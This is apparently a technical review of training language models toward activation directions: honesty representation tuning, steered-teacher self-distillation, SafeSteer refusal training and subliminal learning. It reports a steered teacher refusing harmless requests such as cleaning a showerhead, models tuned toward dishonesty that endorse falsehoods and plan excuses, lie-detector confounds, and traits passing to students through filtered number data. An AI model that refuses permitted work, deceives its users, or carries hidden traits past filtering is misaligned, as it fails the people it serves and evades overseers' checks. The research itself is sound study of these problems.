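Ackerman gave Llama 2 13B Chat simple factual claims and asked it to label each true or false by answering A or B. Each claim appeared once with an honest system prompt and a correct answer, and once with a dishonest system prompt and an incorrect answer. Ackerman recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last 22 tokens of the prompt and the answer letter, took the mean difference between the two versions at each position, and scaled it to length one.

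This produced hundreds of candidate vectors. To choose among them, Ackerman converted each into vocabulary scores to see which words scored highest, checked how well the honest and dishonest prompts separated along it, and tried steering with the promising ones. Ackerman chose vectors from layers 11 to 17 at a single position, the line break just before the word "Answer" at the end of the prompt.

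Fine-tuning used the same claims without the system prompts. At the chosen layers and position, the activation loss was

L_act = 0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

This is 0 when the activation points along v, 0.25 when they are at right angles, and 0.5 when they are opposite. Ackerman describes the 0.5 as a maximum that prevents overfitting, but as a multiplier it can only affect the balance between the two losses, because the activation loss is still lowest at a cosine of one.

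The cosine is computed on the whole activation h, so training can lower the loss in two ways. If h has a component of 1 along v and 10 at right angles to it, the cosine is about 0.1. Training can raise it to 0.5 by increasing the first component to 5.8 or by shrinking the second to 1.7. Shrinking the second would erase most of what the activation represents about the text. While the cosine is small, the gradient points mostly along v, so training begins by adding v. As the cosine rises, a larger share of the gradient goes toward shrinking the second component.

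Ackerman added a cross-entropy loss on the answer tokens, with a lower weight, to keep the output from degenerating. Ackerman also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵ and stopped training when the loss on held-out data levelled off. In *representation tuning*, a forum post about an earlier version of the work, Ackerman had dropped the token loss because Ackerman found it hard to balance and unnecessary. The post also reported that pushing the cosine loss too low produced nonsense.

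The activation loss updated only two sets of attention weights, which determine what a token passes on to later tokens and how the result enters the residual stream. Ackerman had tried other combinations, but these reduced the loss best. Training towards −v in the same way produced a "dishonesty-tuned" model.

### Comparisons with steering and token-only training

Ackerman compared the tuned models with the original model steered at run time, and with models trained on cross-entropy alone to give either correct answer letters ("truth-tuned") or incorrect ones ("lie-tuned").

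The original model was already accurate on simple facts like those in training, and both kinds of honest tuning improved it slightly. Both kinds of dishonest tuning were more effective than steering at making it give false answers. The second test used TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions and superstitions, such as whether the colour red angers bulls. Steering had little effect on these, but honesty tuning significantly improved the model's ability to tell misconceptions from facts. Dishonesty tuning made it endorse many more misconceptions, and was more effective at this than lie tuning.

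For the remaining tests, which were open-ended, Ackerman collected 20 morally ambiguous questions, such as what to do with a lost wallet, and 21 prompts in which a lie would benefit the speaker. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw each pair of responses in both orders and judged which was more honest. If a rater's verdict changed with the order, Ackerman counted the pair as a tie. For each model, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which its response was judged more honest than the original model's, then the percentage on which it was judged less honest. The p-values are from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test that leaves out ties.

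| Model | Rater | Moral questions | Lying prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards honesty | Claude | 60 / 20 (p = 0.083) | 62 / 38 (p = 0.36) |
| Steered towards honesty | GPT-4 | 50 / 20 (p = 0.17) | 52 / 38 (p = 0.57) |
| Truth-tuned | Claude | 30 / 30 (p = 1.0) | 33 / 24 (p = 0.68) |
| Truth-tuned | GPT-4 | 30 / 35 (p = 0.84) | 38 / 14 (p = 0.21) |
| Honesty-tuned | Claude | 65 / 15 (p = 0.029) | 71 / 19 (p = 0.026) |
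| Honesty-tuned | GPT-4 | 60 / 15 (p = 0.041) | 76 / 10 (p = 0.002) |

Only the honesty-tuned model differed significantly from the original, but it was not significantly better than the steered model. When the raters compared the two directly over all 41 prompts, Claude preferred the honesty-tuned model on 51 per cent and the steered one on 27 per cent (p = 0.13). GPT-4's figures were 54 and 27 per cent (p = 0.097). In the dishonest direction the gap was smaller still, with p-values of 0.37 and 0.66. On the moral questions, steering had the larger dishonest effect. The raters rated the original model more honest than the steered one on 80 and 85 per cent of questions, and more honest than the dishonesty-tuned one on 65 and 70 per cent. With so few prompts the test could detect only a large difference, so tuning may still have an advantage over steering.

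The advantage over token-only training is better supported. Honesty tuning beat truth tuning with p-values of 0.043 and 0.048, which would not remain significant after correction for even two tests. Dishonesty tuning beat lie tuning with p-values below 0.001 from both raters.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation loss. Token-only training updated all the weights in the chosen layers, while training with the activation loss updated only part of the attention weights. The token-only models also learned from single letters, so they may have learned little about how to answer an open question.

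Better data can make token-level training much more effective. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Claude models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception. This raised average honesty in five unrelated test settings from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Honesty steering did worse than these simpler methods. A developer choosing between the two kinds of loss should therefore compare an activation-level loss with training on full honest answers.

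Ackerman also checked for general damage by measuring the models' perplexity (how poorly they predict text) on Wikipedia articles. The tuned models scored about the same as the original (p ≈ 1). This is only mildly reassuring, because the training targeted a particular point in a question-and-answer prompt, which Wikipedia articles don't contain. Ackerman noticed informally that the representation-tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

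### What the honesty direction contains

The honest system prompt told the model to pretend that it was always honest, and the dishonest one told it to pretend to be dishonest "when it serves you". Ackerman balanced the answers "true" and "false" across the two groups, but always paired the honest persona with a correct answer and the dishonest persona with an incorrect one. The extraction data therefore resemble the two-feature example with perfect agreement. The groups also differ in role-play, because a chat model normally presents itself as honest. Both prompts begin with "Pretend", but only the dishonest persona requires the model to act out of character.

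The vector is taken at the line break before "Answer", which limits what it can contain. Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so the answer letter, which comes later, can't have influenced the vector, whether it was correct or not. The claim is the same in both versions and cancels out. The vector can therefore reflect only the difference between the two persona instructions and anything the model has already computed from them, which may include whether its coming answer will be true.

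Representation tuning then trains the model to produce a similar activation without a persona instruction. This is close to writing a system prompt into the weights, so the natural baseline is the honest system prompt itself, which Ackerman did not test. Ackerman also did not train towards a random direction as a matched control, so some of the effect could come simply from disturbing those layers.

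The improvement on misconceptions is the best evidence that the direction is related to truth. Those questions don't assign the model a role, and pretending to be honest doesn't by itself reveal which popular beliefs are false. But pretending could make the model more sceptical of familiar claims, which would help on a test made up of myths. The cross-entropy term may also have contributed, since it trained the model on true-or-false questions.

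A change in how willingly the model plays a role would explain the results on the lying prompts at least as well. In one prompt, the model plays a travel agent who earns a large commission on holidays at a resort with many complaints, and a customer asks about the complaints. A model that has become less willing to play the travel agent would answer more honestly even if its representation of honesty had not changed.

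The model's answers to the moral questions suggest a dishonest persona. When asked about the lost wallet, the dishonesty-tuned model said it would keep it and spend the money on a nice meal, and it prepared excuses in case anyone found out. Keeping a wallet doesn't involve asserting anything false, but it is selfish, as one would expect from a character who is dishonest when it serves them.

The activations also suggest that the direction isn't necessary for correct answers. Honesty tuning greatly increased the cosine similarity between v and the activations at the targeted layers. Truth tuning reduced it, even though the truth-tuned model also answered simple facts more accurately than the original. Ackerman infers that the truth-tuned model produced correct answers by a different mechanism. Truth tuning may have taught the model a narrow skill without changing its honesty, which would explain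 its poor results on open questions. The same pattern could also occur if v mainly represented a persona.

In *Representation tuning*, Ackerman reports a clearer failure from the earlier version of the work. Steering that model towards dishonesty made it call more claims "false", whether or not they were, and stronger steering increased the effect. The vector came from the final token, where the answer letter was visible, and at least part of it seems to have represented the word "false". Ackerman chose a different position for the final paper but still warned that "it takes considerable care to isolate the behavior of interest" from confounding influences.

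In the same post, the honesty-tuned model was also harder to steer towards dishonesty, which might suggest more robust honesty. A reader objected that training had pushed the model away from the same vector used to steer it. The model would therefore resist that vector regardless of what the vector represented.

### Later tests of honesty directions

More recent studies have tested how well directions built from honest and dishonest instructions or personas detect lies. The same confounds arise in this work, although it did not test Ackerman's vector, and a direction that detects a trait poorly might still steer it.

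von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected true answers from three models in their normal role and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which was which. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, with 0.5 for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, a detector based on the honesty instructions in *Representation Engineering* fell from 0.92 to 0.82 when the prompt was shared. A second detector, trained on nearly the same data with a different classifier, fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

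Both detectors failed when correct answers broke a formatting rule and incorrect ones followed it, scoring 0.07 and 0.17. This may be because the detectors' training data pair the same true statements with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie, so the "dishonest" examples are also the ones that disobey the instruction. LoRRA's contrast c has the same flaw, because the answer text stays the same when the prompt requests an untruthful answer. Ackerman's pairs avoid it because the answers match the persona in both groups.

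Role-play also makes the MASK results for LoRRA harder to interpret. Many of the benchmark's prompts give the model a character with a reason to lie, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model playing such a character may have no intent to deceive. Training that makes a model less likely to stay in character could therefore raise its MASK score without making it more honest when it isn't playing a character.

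Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested persona directions more directly. They subtracted the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones and used the result to detect lies in four models. In three of the four, with a broad enough set of characters, the direction ranked lies better than classifiers trained on a single dataset, so persona directions carry useful information about deception. But the directions did much worse on false denials of knowledge. When lies and honest denials used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", the main persona directions did no better than random directions could in Llama and Qwen, and barely better in Gemma, though one of them did outperform random directions in Mistral.

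As an alternative, Al Zami and colleagues held the reply fixed and varied what the model knew. They paired questions it could answer with questions nobody could answer and followed each with the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

von Klinski and colleagues also changed the extraction data. They added examples in which the system prompt demands a wrong answer and labelled each response by whether it was factually correct, so that truth no longer went along with obedience. The new detector scored 0.98 on the shared-prompt test and 1.0 on the formatting test. It had an advantage on the formatting test, because its training data targeted that kind of confound, but the personas were new to it. Both groups used their directions mainly to detect lies, so it remains to be seen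 whether these would also make better training targets.

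## Activation-conditioned self-distillation: matching a steered copy of the model

Representation tuning directly compares a model's activations with a vector. A developer can instead run a frozen copy of the model with the vector added, and train the model to predict the same next tokens as that copy. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) used a steered teacher like this to improve mathematical reasoning in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*.

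Activation-conditioned self-distillation (ACSD) adapts on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities at every position. The teacher is usually a stronger model, but Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used a frozen copy of the student and gave it a reference solution that the student could not see. They call this on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). ACSD replaces the reference solution with a steering vector.

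### Building the steered teacher

The base model first writes four responses to each of 512 mathematics problems with known answers. A response goes into the positive group if its final answer is correct and it is at most B tokens long. All other responses, whether wrong, unfinished or correct but too long, go into the contrast group. Lu and colleagues set B to 8,192 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model they studied in most detail, and to 4,096 for four others.

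They then record the activations at one layer for the first B tokens of each response, or for all its tokens if there are fewer. The direction is a mean difference with two normalisations:

μ⁺ = average of h/‖h‖ over all tokens in the positive group

μ⁻ = average of h/‖h‖ over all tokens in the contrast group

d = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

Dividing each activation by its norm stops a few tokens with very large activations from dominating the average. Long responses still have more influence than short ones because every token has equal weight.

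The teacher replaces the activation at each response position with

h̃ = h + α‖h‖d

The shift scales with the activation's length, so α = 0.3 moves each token's activation by 30 per cent of its length.

To choose the layer and α, Lu and colleagues tested whether steering could help the model reach the correct answer from partial responses in the contrast group. They took one response to each of 256 new problems, cut it off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its length, and had the base model finish it twice, with up to 12,288 further tokens. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 26.6 per cent of the continuations reached the correct answer without steering. Steering with α = 0.3 at layer 18, chosen from 78 combinations, raised this to 66.0 per cent. The same procedure gave an α of only 0.05 for the two Qwen3 models.

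### The training loss

During training, the student answers new problems without steering, in responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Teacher and student both read the problem and the student's response so far, and each computes a distribution for the next token. With q for the teacher's distribution, p for the student's and T for the number of tokens in the response, the loss is

L_ACSD = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ min(qₜ(i) log(qₜ(i)/pₜ(i)), τ)

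The inner sum would be KL(q ‖ p) without the cap τ, which Lu and colleagues set to 0.06. Only the student's weights change, and after 200 updates the developer discards the teacher and the vector.

Steering edits the model's activations to produce the target, but the loss compares output distributions. The student can therefore match the target without its activations at layer 18 resembling the steered ones. Training on outputs can still transfer a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes students that acquire a teacher's steering vector from the teacher's filtered outputs alone.

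The cap comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that stylistic words had much larger divergences than mathematical tokens and dominated training. But capping individual terms can lower the loss when the student moves away from the teacher. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The two terms of the KL divergence are −0.24 and 0.55, which sum to 0.31. With the second term capped at 0.06, the loss is −0.18. If the student moves further from the teacher, to 0.99 and 0.01, the KL divergence rises to 1.18 but the capped loss falls to −0.24. Both capped losses are lower than the loss of zero the student would get by matching the teacher exactly.

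Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Clipping Reverses Correction*, proved that this reversal happens for every capped token, with the gradient pushing the student's score down when it should go up. When they trained Qwen3-4B with and without the cap in four settings, the capped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many responses that ended in endless repetition. Their teacher saw reference solutions, and they allowed responses of at least 8,192 tokens, so ACSD may be less affected. But Zhao and colleagues found that the cap prevented a collapse in accuracy, and *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) reports the same for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. Lu and colleagues kept the cap without testing its effect.

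### Adding the term to supervised fine-tuning

ACSD replaces SFT. The student never trains on a given answer, and the known answers serve only to sort responses and choose the steering settings. A developer who wants both could use the steered teacher's divergence as the second term of the combined objective:

L = L_SFT + λ·L_ACSD

The first term uses given answers y and the second uses responses that the student has just written, so each update needs two sets of text. It would be cheaper to compute both terms on the given answers. Without the cap, the loss for one token is then

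−log p(y) + λ KL(q ‖ p) = −Σᵢ (1[i = y] + λqᵢ) log pᵢ + constant

where 1[i = y] is one for the given token and zero for all others. This is a cross-entropy loss, scaled by 1 + λ, whose target is a weighted average of the given token and the teacher's distribution. If λ = 1 and the teacher gives the answer token a probability of 0.2, the student learns to give it 0.6. The cheaper version loses the benefit of on-policy training, though, because the student gets no feedback on the kind of text it writes itself.

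Lu and colleagues tried neither version, but their SFT baseline suggests that the two terms could conflict, since training on reference solutions lowered average accuracy in four of the five models. Zhao and colleagues saw similar drops and attributed them to the solutions' concise style, which made the models reason less at test time. A divergence term can also serve the opposite purpose, as in KL-then-steer, which uses one to cancel a vector's side effects.

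### Results on five models

Lu and colleagues tested the trained students on four sets of 30 competition problems, sampling 12 responses per problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a problem and rewards the correct ones.

| Model | Base | SFT | OPSD | GRPO | ACSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
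| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 59.6 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 59.9 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 61.0 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

ACSD had the highest average on every model, leading the best alternative by 0.1 to 1.6 points, but with 1,440 responses per model, chance can move an average by about a point. Its improvement over the base model was larger, at 2.2 to 4.7 points, but may be inflated because Lu and colleagues followed Zhao and colleagues in reporting peak scores over the course of training. In the original OPSD experiments with Qwen3-4B, the base model scored 61.2, the checkpoint after 100 updates scored 61.4, and the peak was 63.6, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing the peak.

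The OPSD baseline is also less stable than the table suggests. Kaur, Ri and colleagues found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) that OPSD lowered the accuracy of all five reasoning models they trained on long mathematical solutions. Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1 to 53.4 per cent, and Qwen3-8B from 63.5 to 57.8. A similar Qwen3-4B run with thinking mode turned off during training kept the model's original accuracy. ACSD's lead over OPSD therefore depends a good deal on OPSD's training settings.

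Lu and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model on programming problems, using a direction derived from its own attempts at them. The share of test problems it solved rose from 49.6 to 51.0 per cent on a single attempt, and from 65.7 to 70.9 per cent when it needed to succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

Steering was expected to help most in long responses, because a teacher with a reference solution has less to correct as the student's response grows, while a vector added at every token keeps changing the predictions. On fixed responses, OPSD's updates were 97 per cent as large as ACSD's in the first 2,000 tokens and 66 per cent as large beyond 16,000. But both methods trained on only the first 4,096 tokens of each response, where the difference is small, so that difference can hardly explain the results in the table.

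The steered teacher can reason poorly when it generates whole responses. Steering reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67.6 to 25.6 per cent, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had the same α of 0.3, from 40.4 to 13.8 per cent. The other three models were steered less strongly, and their accuracy changed by less than two points. Errors probably build up because the model continues from its own steered tokens. During training, the teacher only predicts the next token in a response that the student generated, and the student may move only part of the way toward that prediction. A developer who tests a vector at run time could therefore reject one that would have made a good training target.

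### What the direction encodes

Lu and colleagues designed the direction to separate successful from unsuccessful reasoning, and the token budget adds a distinction between quick and slow successes. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, this second distinction makes up most of the contrast. The positive group has 914 responses. The contrast group has 913 correct responses that went over the budget and 221 incorrect or unfinished ones, so about 80 per cent of the "unsuccessful" responses were correct.

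In the two-feature example, let a be +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, and let b be +1 for a response within the budget and −1 for a longer one. Both features average +1 in the positive group. In the contrast group, a averages 0.61 and b averages at most −0.61. The mean difference is therefore 0.39 along a and at least 1.61 along b. If the model represents the two features equally strongly, the direction's component for response length is at least four times its component for correctness.

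Separate training runs with each contrast support the same conclusion. A direction computed from short and long responses improved the student throughout the first 100 updates, even though all the responses were correct. Lu and colleagues then removed length from the contrast by matching each of the 221 incorrect responses with a correct one of similar length. Training with that direction helped at first, but the student later performed worse than the base model. The smaller groups make this second direction noisier, but that is unlikely to fully explain the result, because a full ACSD direction from just 64 responses still raised accuracy to 70.8 per cent.

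The full direction reached a higher peak than the short–long one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the incorrect responses add complementary information. They may be right, but a difference between two training runs is weak evidence, and correctness alone failed, which counts against their conclusion.

Accuracy declined over training when the direction was random, shuffled or reversed, so the gains don't come from just any disturbance to the teacher. However, the controls were at some disadvantage because they used the layer and strength that Lu and colleagues had chosen for the real direction. They also don't distinguish efficiency from correctness.

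Calibration may also have favoured efficiency. Most of the unfinished responses in that test would have been correct but were too long, so steering that only made the model finish sooner would let more of them reach an answer within the limit, without correcting any mistakes.

"Efficiency" describes the direction only loosely. Responses within the budget contribute activations from their conclusions, but overlong responses contribute only their first 8,192 tokens and never reach a conclusion, so the direction might partly represent being close to an answer. It might also represent the problem being easy, since Lu and colleagues did not pair responses to the same problem and easy problems tend to have short solutions. A further experiment makes this second possibility look less likely. They extracted a direction from easy problems only, which had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original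 and raised accuracy on the same benchmarks to 70.6 per cent after training on hard problems.

The teacher's effect on the end-of-text token was close to zero, and training helped even when Lu and colleagues cut responses off after about 1,000 tokens, before most of them would have reached a conclusion, so the student learns more than when to stop. In passages where the model was unsure, the teacher made "probably", "perhaps" and "However" less likely but "wait" and "Actually" more likely. In final answers it favoured "Therefore" over "But". The teacher seems to reduce hesitation while preserving self-correction, which is more useful than just making responses shorter.

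*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes how other researchers have similarly built vectors for concise reasoning by subtracting activations on verbose responses from those on concise ones. *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering towards efficiency at run time shortened reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy, and often with a gain. The timing of steering can matter. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8 to 20 per cent but lowered accuracy on harder problems. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of the accuracy loss but shortened responses less.

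On balance, the evidence suggests that the direction mainly encodes efficiency rather than correctness. Lu and colleagues do not report how long the trained students' responses were, or how many hit the limit of 38,912 tokens in the mathematics tests. Unfinished responses rarely contain a final answer, so a student that wastes fewer tokens could score higher without reasoning any better. This would still be an improvement for a developer who wants more correct answers within a fixed budget, but calling the vector a "correct reasoning" direction would be a mistake.

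### Forward and reverse KL

Lu and colleagues minimise the forward KL, KL(q ‖ p), where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. This loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The reverse KL, KL(p ‖ q), weights tokens by the student's probability instead and penalises the student for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

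Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. One student gives all three a probability of one third. Another gives one good token 0.96 and the other two tokens 0.02 each.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly over all three | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits to one good token | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good tokens, even though that student often picks the bad one, while the reverse KL is lower for the student that concentrates on a single good token. Both divergences reach zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters when the student can't do that or when training stops early.

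Zhao and colleagues compared the forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B, with the cap in place. On one set of competition problems, the forward KL raised accuracy from 36.7 to 43.9 per cent after 50 updates, and accuracy was still 41.1 per cent after 100. With the reverse KL, it reached 37.5 per cent and then fell to 35.0. *Learning from the Self-future* reports the opposite ranking, so the result doesn't generalise to all self-distillation. Lu and colleagues used only the forward KL.

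### SafeSteer: refusing with fifty tokens

Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a steered teacher in *SafeSteer* to make models refuse harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and added it to the teacher's activations at every token. The direction evidently induces refusal whether or not a request is harmful. The steered teachers refused 95 to 100 per cent of 805 harmless prompts, and one declined to explain how to clean a showerhead, saying that doing so "can be harmful to your health and the environment".

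Matching this teacher everywhere would ruin the student. Li and colleagues trained only on 100 harmful prompts, and they restricted the loss to a set S of 50 "safety tokens":

L = Σ_{i∈S} p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

To find these tokens, they had the steered teacher respond to harmless instructions and compared its probabilities with the base model's over the first five to seven tokens. At each position, the 200 tokens whose log-probability rose most each received one vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes became S.

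For each model, the table gives the average rate of unsafe responses on seven safety benchmarks and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, before and after training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | 2.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 → 1.5 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | 1.6 → 1.2 |

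The students learned to refuse somewhat more but, unlike the teacher, did not refuse everything, and their average scores on general tasks changed by less than one point. The benefit was large for the Qwen models and slight for Llama-3-8B. The choice of prompts must have helped, since it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and the direction did not.

The loss is also weaker than a full reverse KL, which is lowest when student and teacher agree. It ignores tokens outside S, so the student can lower it by moving probability to them. Each term is p log(p/q), where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, and is lowest at p = q/e, about 37 per cent of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives the safety tokens a total of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student gives them 0.33. When Li and colleagues rescaled both distributions to sum to one over S, unsafe responses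 in Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent, but its average score on general tasks dropped from 69.2 to 66.1.

The selection of the token set S gives an example of a correlated feature. When the researchers chose S using responses from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, it was full of line breaks and other formatting tokens. Training then taught the model to insert blank lines, and its rate of unsafe responses on one jailbreak benchmark rose from 1 to 75 per cent. When they used responses from the steered teacher, S contained words like "illegal" and "unethical". A developer can at least notice this problem by reading the list of 50 tokens.

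Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL lowered the average score on mathematics and programming in all four models, by up to 4.3 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the reverse KL suits refusal, where the student should settle on one clear behaviour. But the comparison covers only general abilities, so it shows that the reverse KL harmed them less, not which of the two teaches refusal better.

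### Steering against the reference solution

The drop in accuracy Kaur and colleagues observed under OPSD seems to come from the reference solution. A larger teacher without the reference raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent, but the same teacher with the reference lowered it to 35.0. They found that a teacher given the reference discourages words like "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a correction.

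Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, keep the reference solution and try to correct its effects with two directions. The reference direction contrasts passages in which the teacher mentions the solution with passages in which it doesn't. The reconsideration direction contrasts sentences that begin with words such as "wait", "maybe" or "let me check" with other sentences. They subtract the first from the teacher's activations and add the second:

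h̃ = h − α_ref v_ref + α_recon v_recon

Training minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the student's and the steered teacher's distributions. This symmetric measure averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. The next table gives average accuracy on three competition sets and, in brackets, the percentage of responses that cite a reference solution.

| Model | Base | OPSD | OPSD, random vector | OPSD, both directions |
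|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 (13.6) | 52.5 (66.7) | 50.0 (71.4) | 61.1 (13.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 (20.0) | 58.9 (63.9) | 60.0 (65.8) | 66.1 (19.2) |
| OLMo-7B | 63.9 (20.6) | 60.6 (32.2) | 57.5 (28.9) | 63.3 (13.3) |

After ordinary OPSD, about two thirds of the Qwen students' responses cited a solution the students had never seen. Using the two directions removed this habit and recovered at least nearly all of the lost accuracy, while a random vector of the same length did not. The gains over the base model are at most 1.7 points on 360 responses, which could be chance, and OLMo-7B stayed slightly below its base model. In Qwen3-4B, either direction alone improved on ordinary OPSD but left the student below the base model. Prompting the teacher to double-check its work and not mention the reference made things worse.

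The reference direction may represent particular phrases more than reliance on the solution. Chen and colleagues found the positive examples by searching for expressions such as "example solution", and they measured success with the same kind of search. A student could stop using these phrases and still take the unexplained shortcuts that a teacher with the answer encourages. The search is also imprecise, since it flagged 14 to 21 per cent of the base models' responses even though those models had no reference to cite. The recovery in accuracy is better evidence that the direction affects more than wording.

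The evidence that the reconsideration direction restores a lost behaviour is weaker. Ordinary OPSD barely changed how often the students used hesitation words. In Qwen3-4B the rate was 13.7 per thousand tokens before training and 13.9 afterwards, and in the other two models it fell by less than one per thousand. Training with both directions raised the rate above the base model's in all three, to 16.8 in Qwen3-8B. The added hesitation may still help, but a competing method that Chen and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B was less accurate than theirs, although it produced slightly more hesitation and fewer citations.

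Chen and colleagues steer the teacher towards "maybe" and "perhaps", whereas the ACSD teacher makes such words less likely when the model is unsure. The two results are compatible because the first vector counteracts the influence of a reference solution, while the ACSD vector modifies a teacher that has no reference solution. Neither result shows that hesitation is good or bad for reasoning in general, and a developer would need to retest a vector's direction before using it with the other kind of teacher.

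## Subliminal learning: students that inherit a whole steering vector

A student trained on a steered teacher's predictions learns from everything the steering vector changes in them. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the student can recover much of the vector, even from text that seems unrelated to the steered trait.

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same original model as the teacher but had no system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Qwen2.5 7B named cats 2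 per cent of the time before such training and 68 per cent afterwards, averaged over six runs.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that this would be less surprising if the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which include a probability for "cat" at every position. But these students were trained only on the numbers sampled from the teacher.

### Teacher and student vectors

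Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, who wrote *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction in the residual stream. They define two vectors, both averaged over the training prompts x. With h₀ for the original model's activation and h for the student's,

v_teacher = average of h₀(trait prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x)

v_student = average of h(neutral prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x)

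The teacher vector is a mean-difference direction that contrasts two system prompts. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the activations.

Blank and colleagues trained students with rank-8 LoRA and tracked the cosine similarity between the teacher and student vectors over the first 1,000 training steps. It rose steadily for every trait but stayed near 0.1 for control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. The vectors might also have been similar because of something all the trait prompts share, so the researchers subtracted the average over traits from each vector. The cosine similarity was still high between teacher and student vectors for the same trait, and was typically close to zero between those for different traits.

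They then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary for the effect.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v_student to the original model at run time | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Undo the student's change along v_student at run time | More than half of the trait behaviour disappears |
| Add v_teacher to the original model while it writes the numbers, with no trait prompt | Students trained on the numbers acquire the trait |
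| Remove v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it writes the numbers | Students trained on the numbers acquire almost none of the trait |

In the second test, Blank and colleagues replaced the component of the student's activations along v_student with the original model's, because setting it to zero could have produced activations unlike any in normal use. Some of the trait behaviour remained, and adding v_student to the original Qwen model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats. They therefore don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

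Another of the paper's measurements also suggests that v_teacher is only part of the explanation. Adding half of v_teacher at the start of the model's turn lowered the original model's loss on the teacher's numbers by 0.045 per token, while the full system prompt lowered it by 0.141. The vector therefore accounted for about a third of the prompt's influence on the numbers.

The tests also took the teacher and student vectors from different layers. In Qwen, the teacher vectors came from layers 20 and 23 and the student vector from layer 10. The tests show that one direction matters a great deal in the teacher and one in the student, but the evidence that the two correspond comes from the cosine measurements.

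### Teachers with a steering vector instead of a prompt

A system prompt changes activations at many layers and positions, whereas a steered teacher differs from the original model by one known vector. Blank and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with steering vectors in place of the system prompt. They used random vectors, randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, and mean-difference vectors for traits such as happiness and talking like a pirate. They call the general effect, in which a student trained on a steered teacher's outputs learns the steering vector, steering vector distillation.

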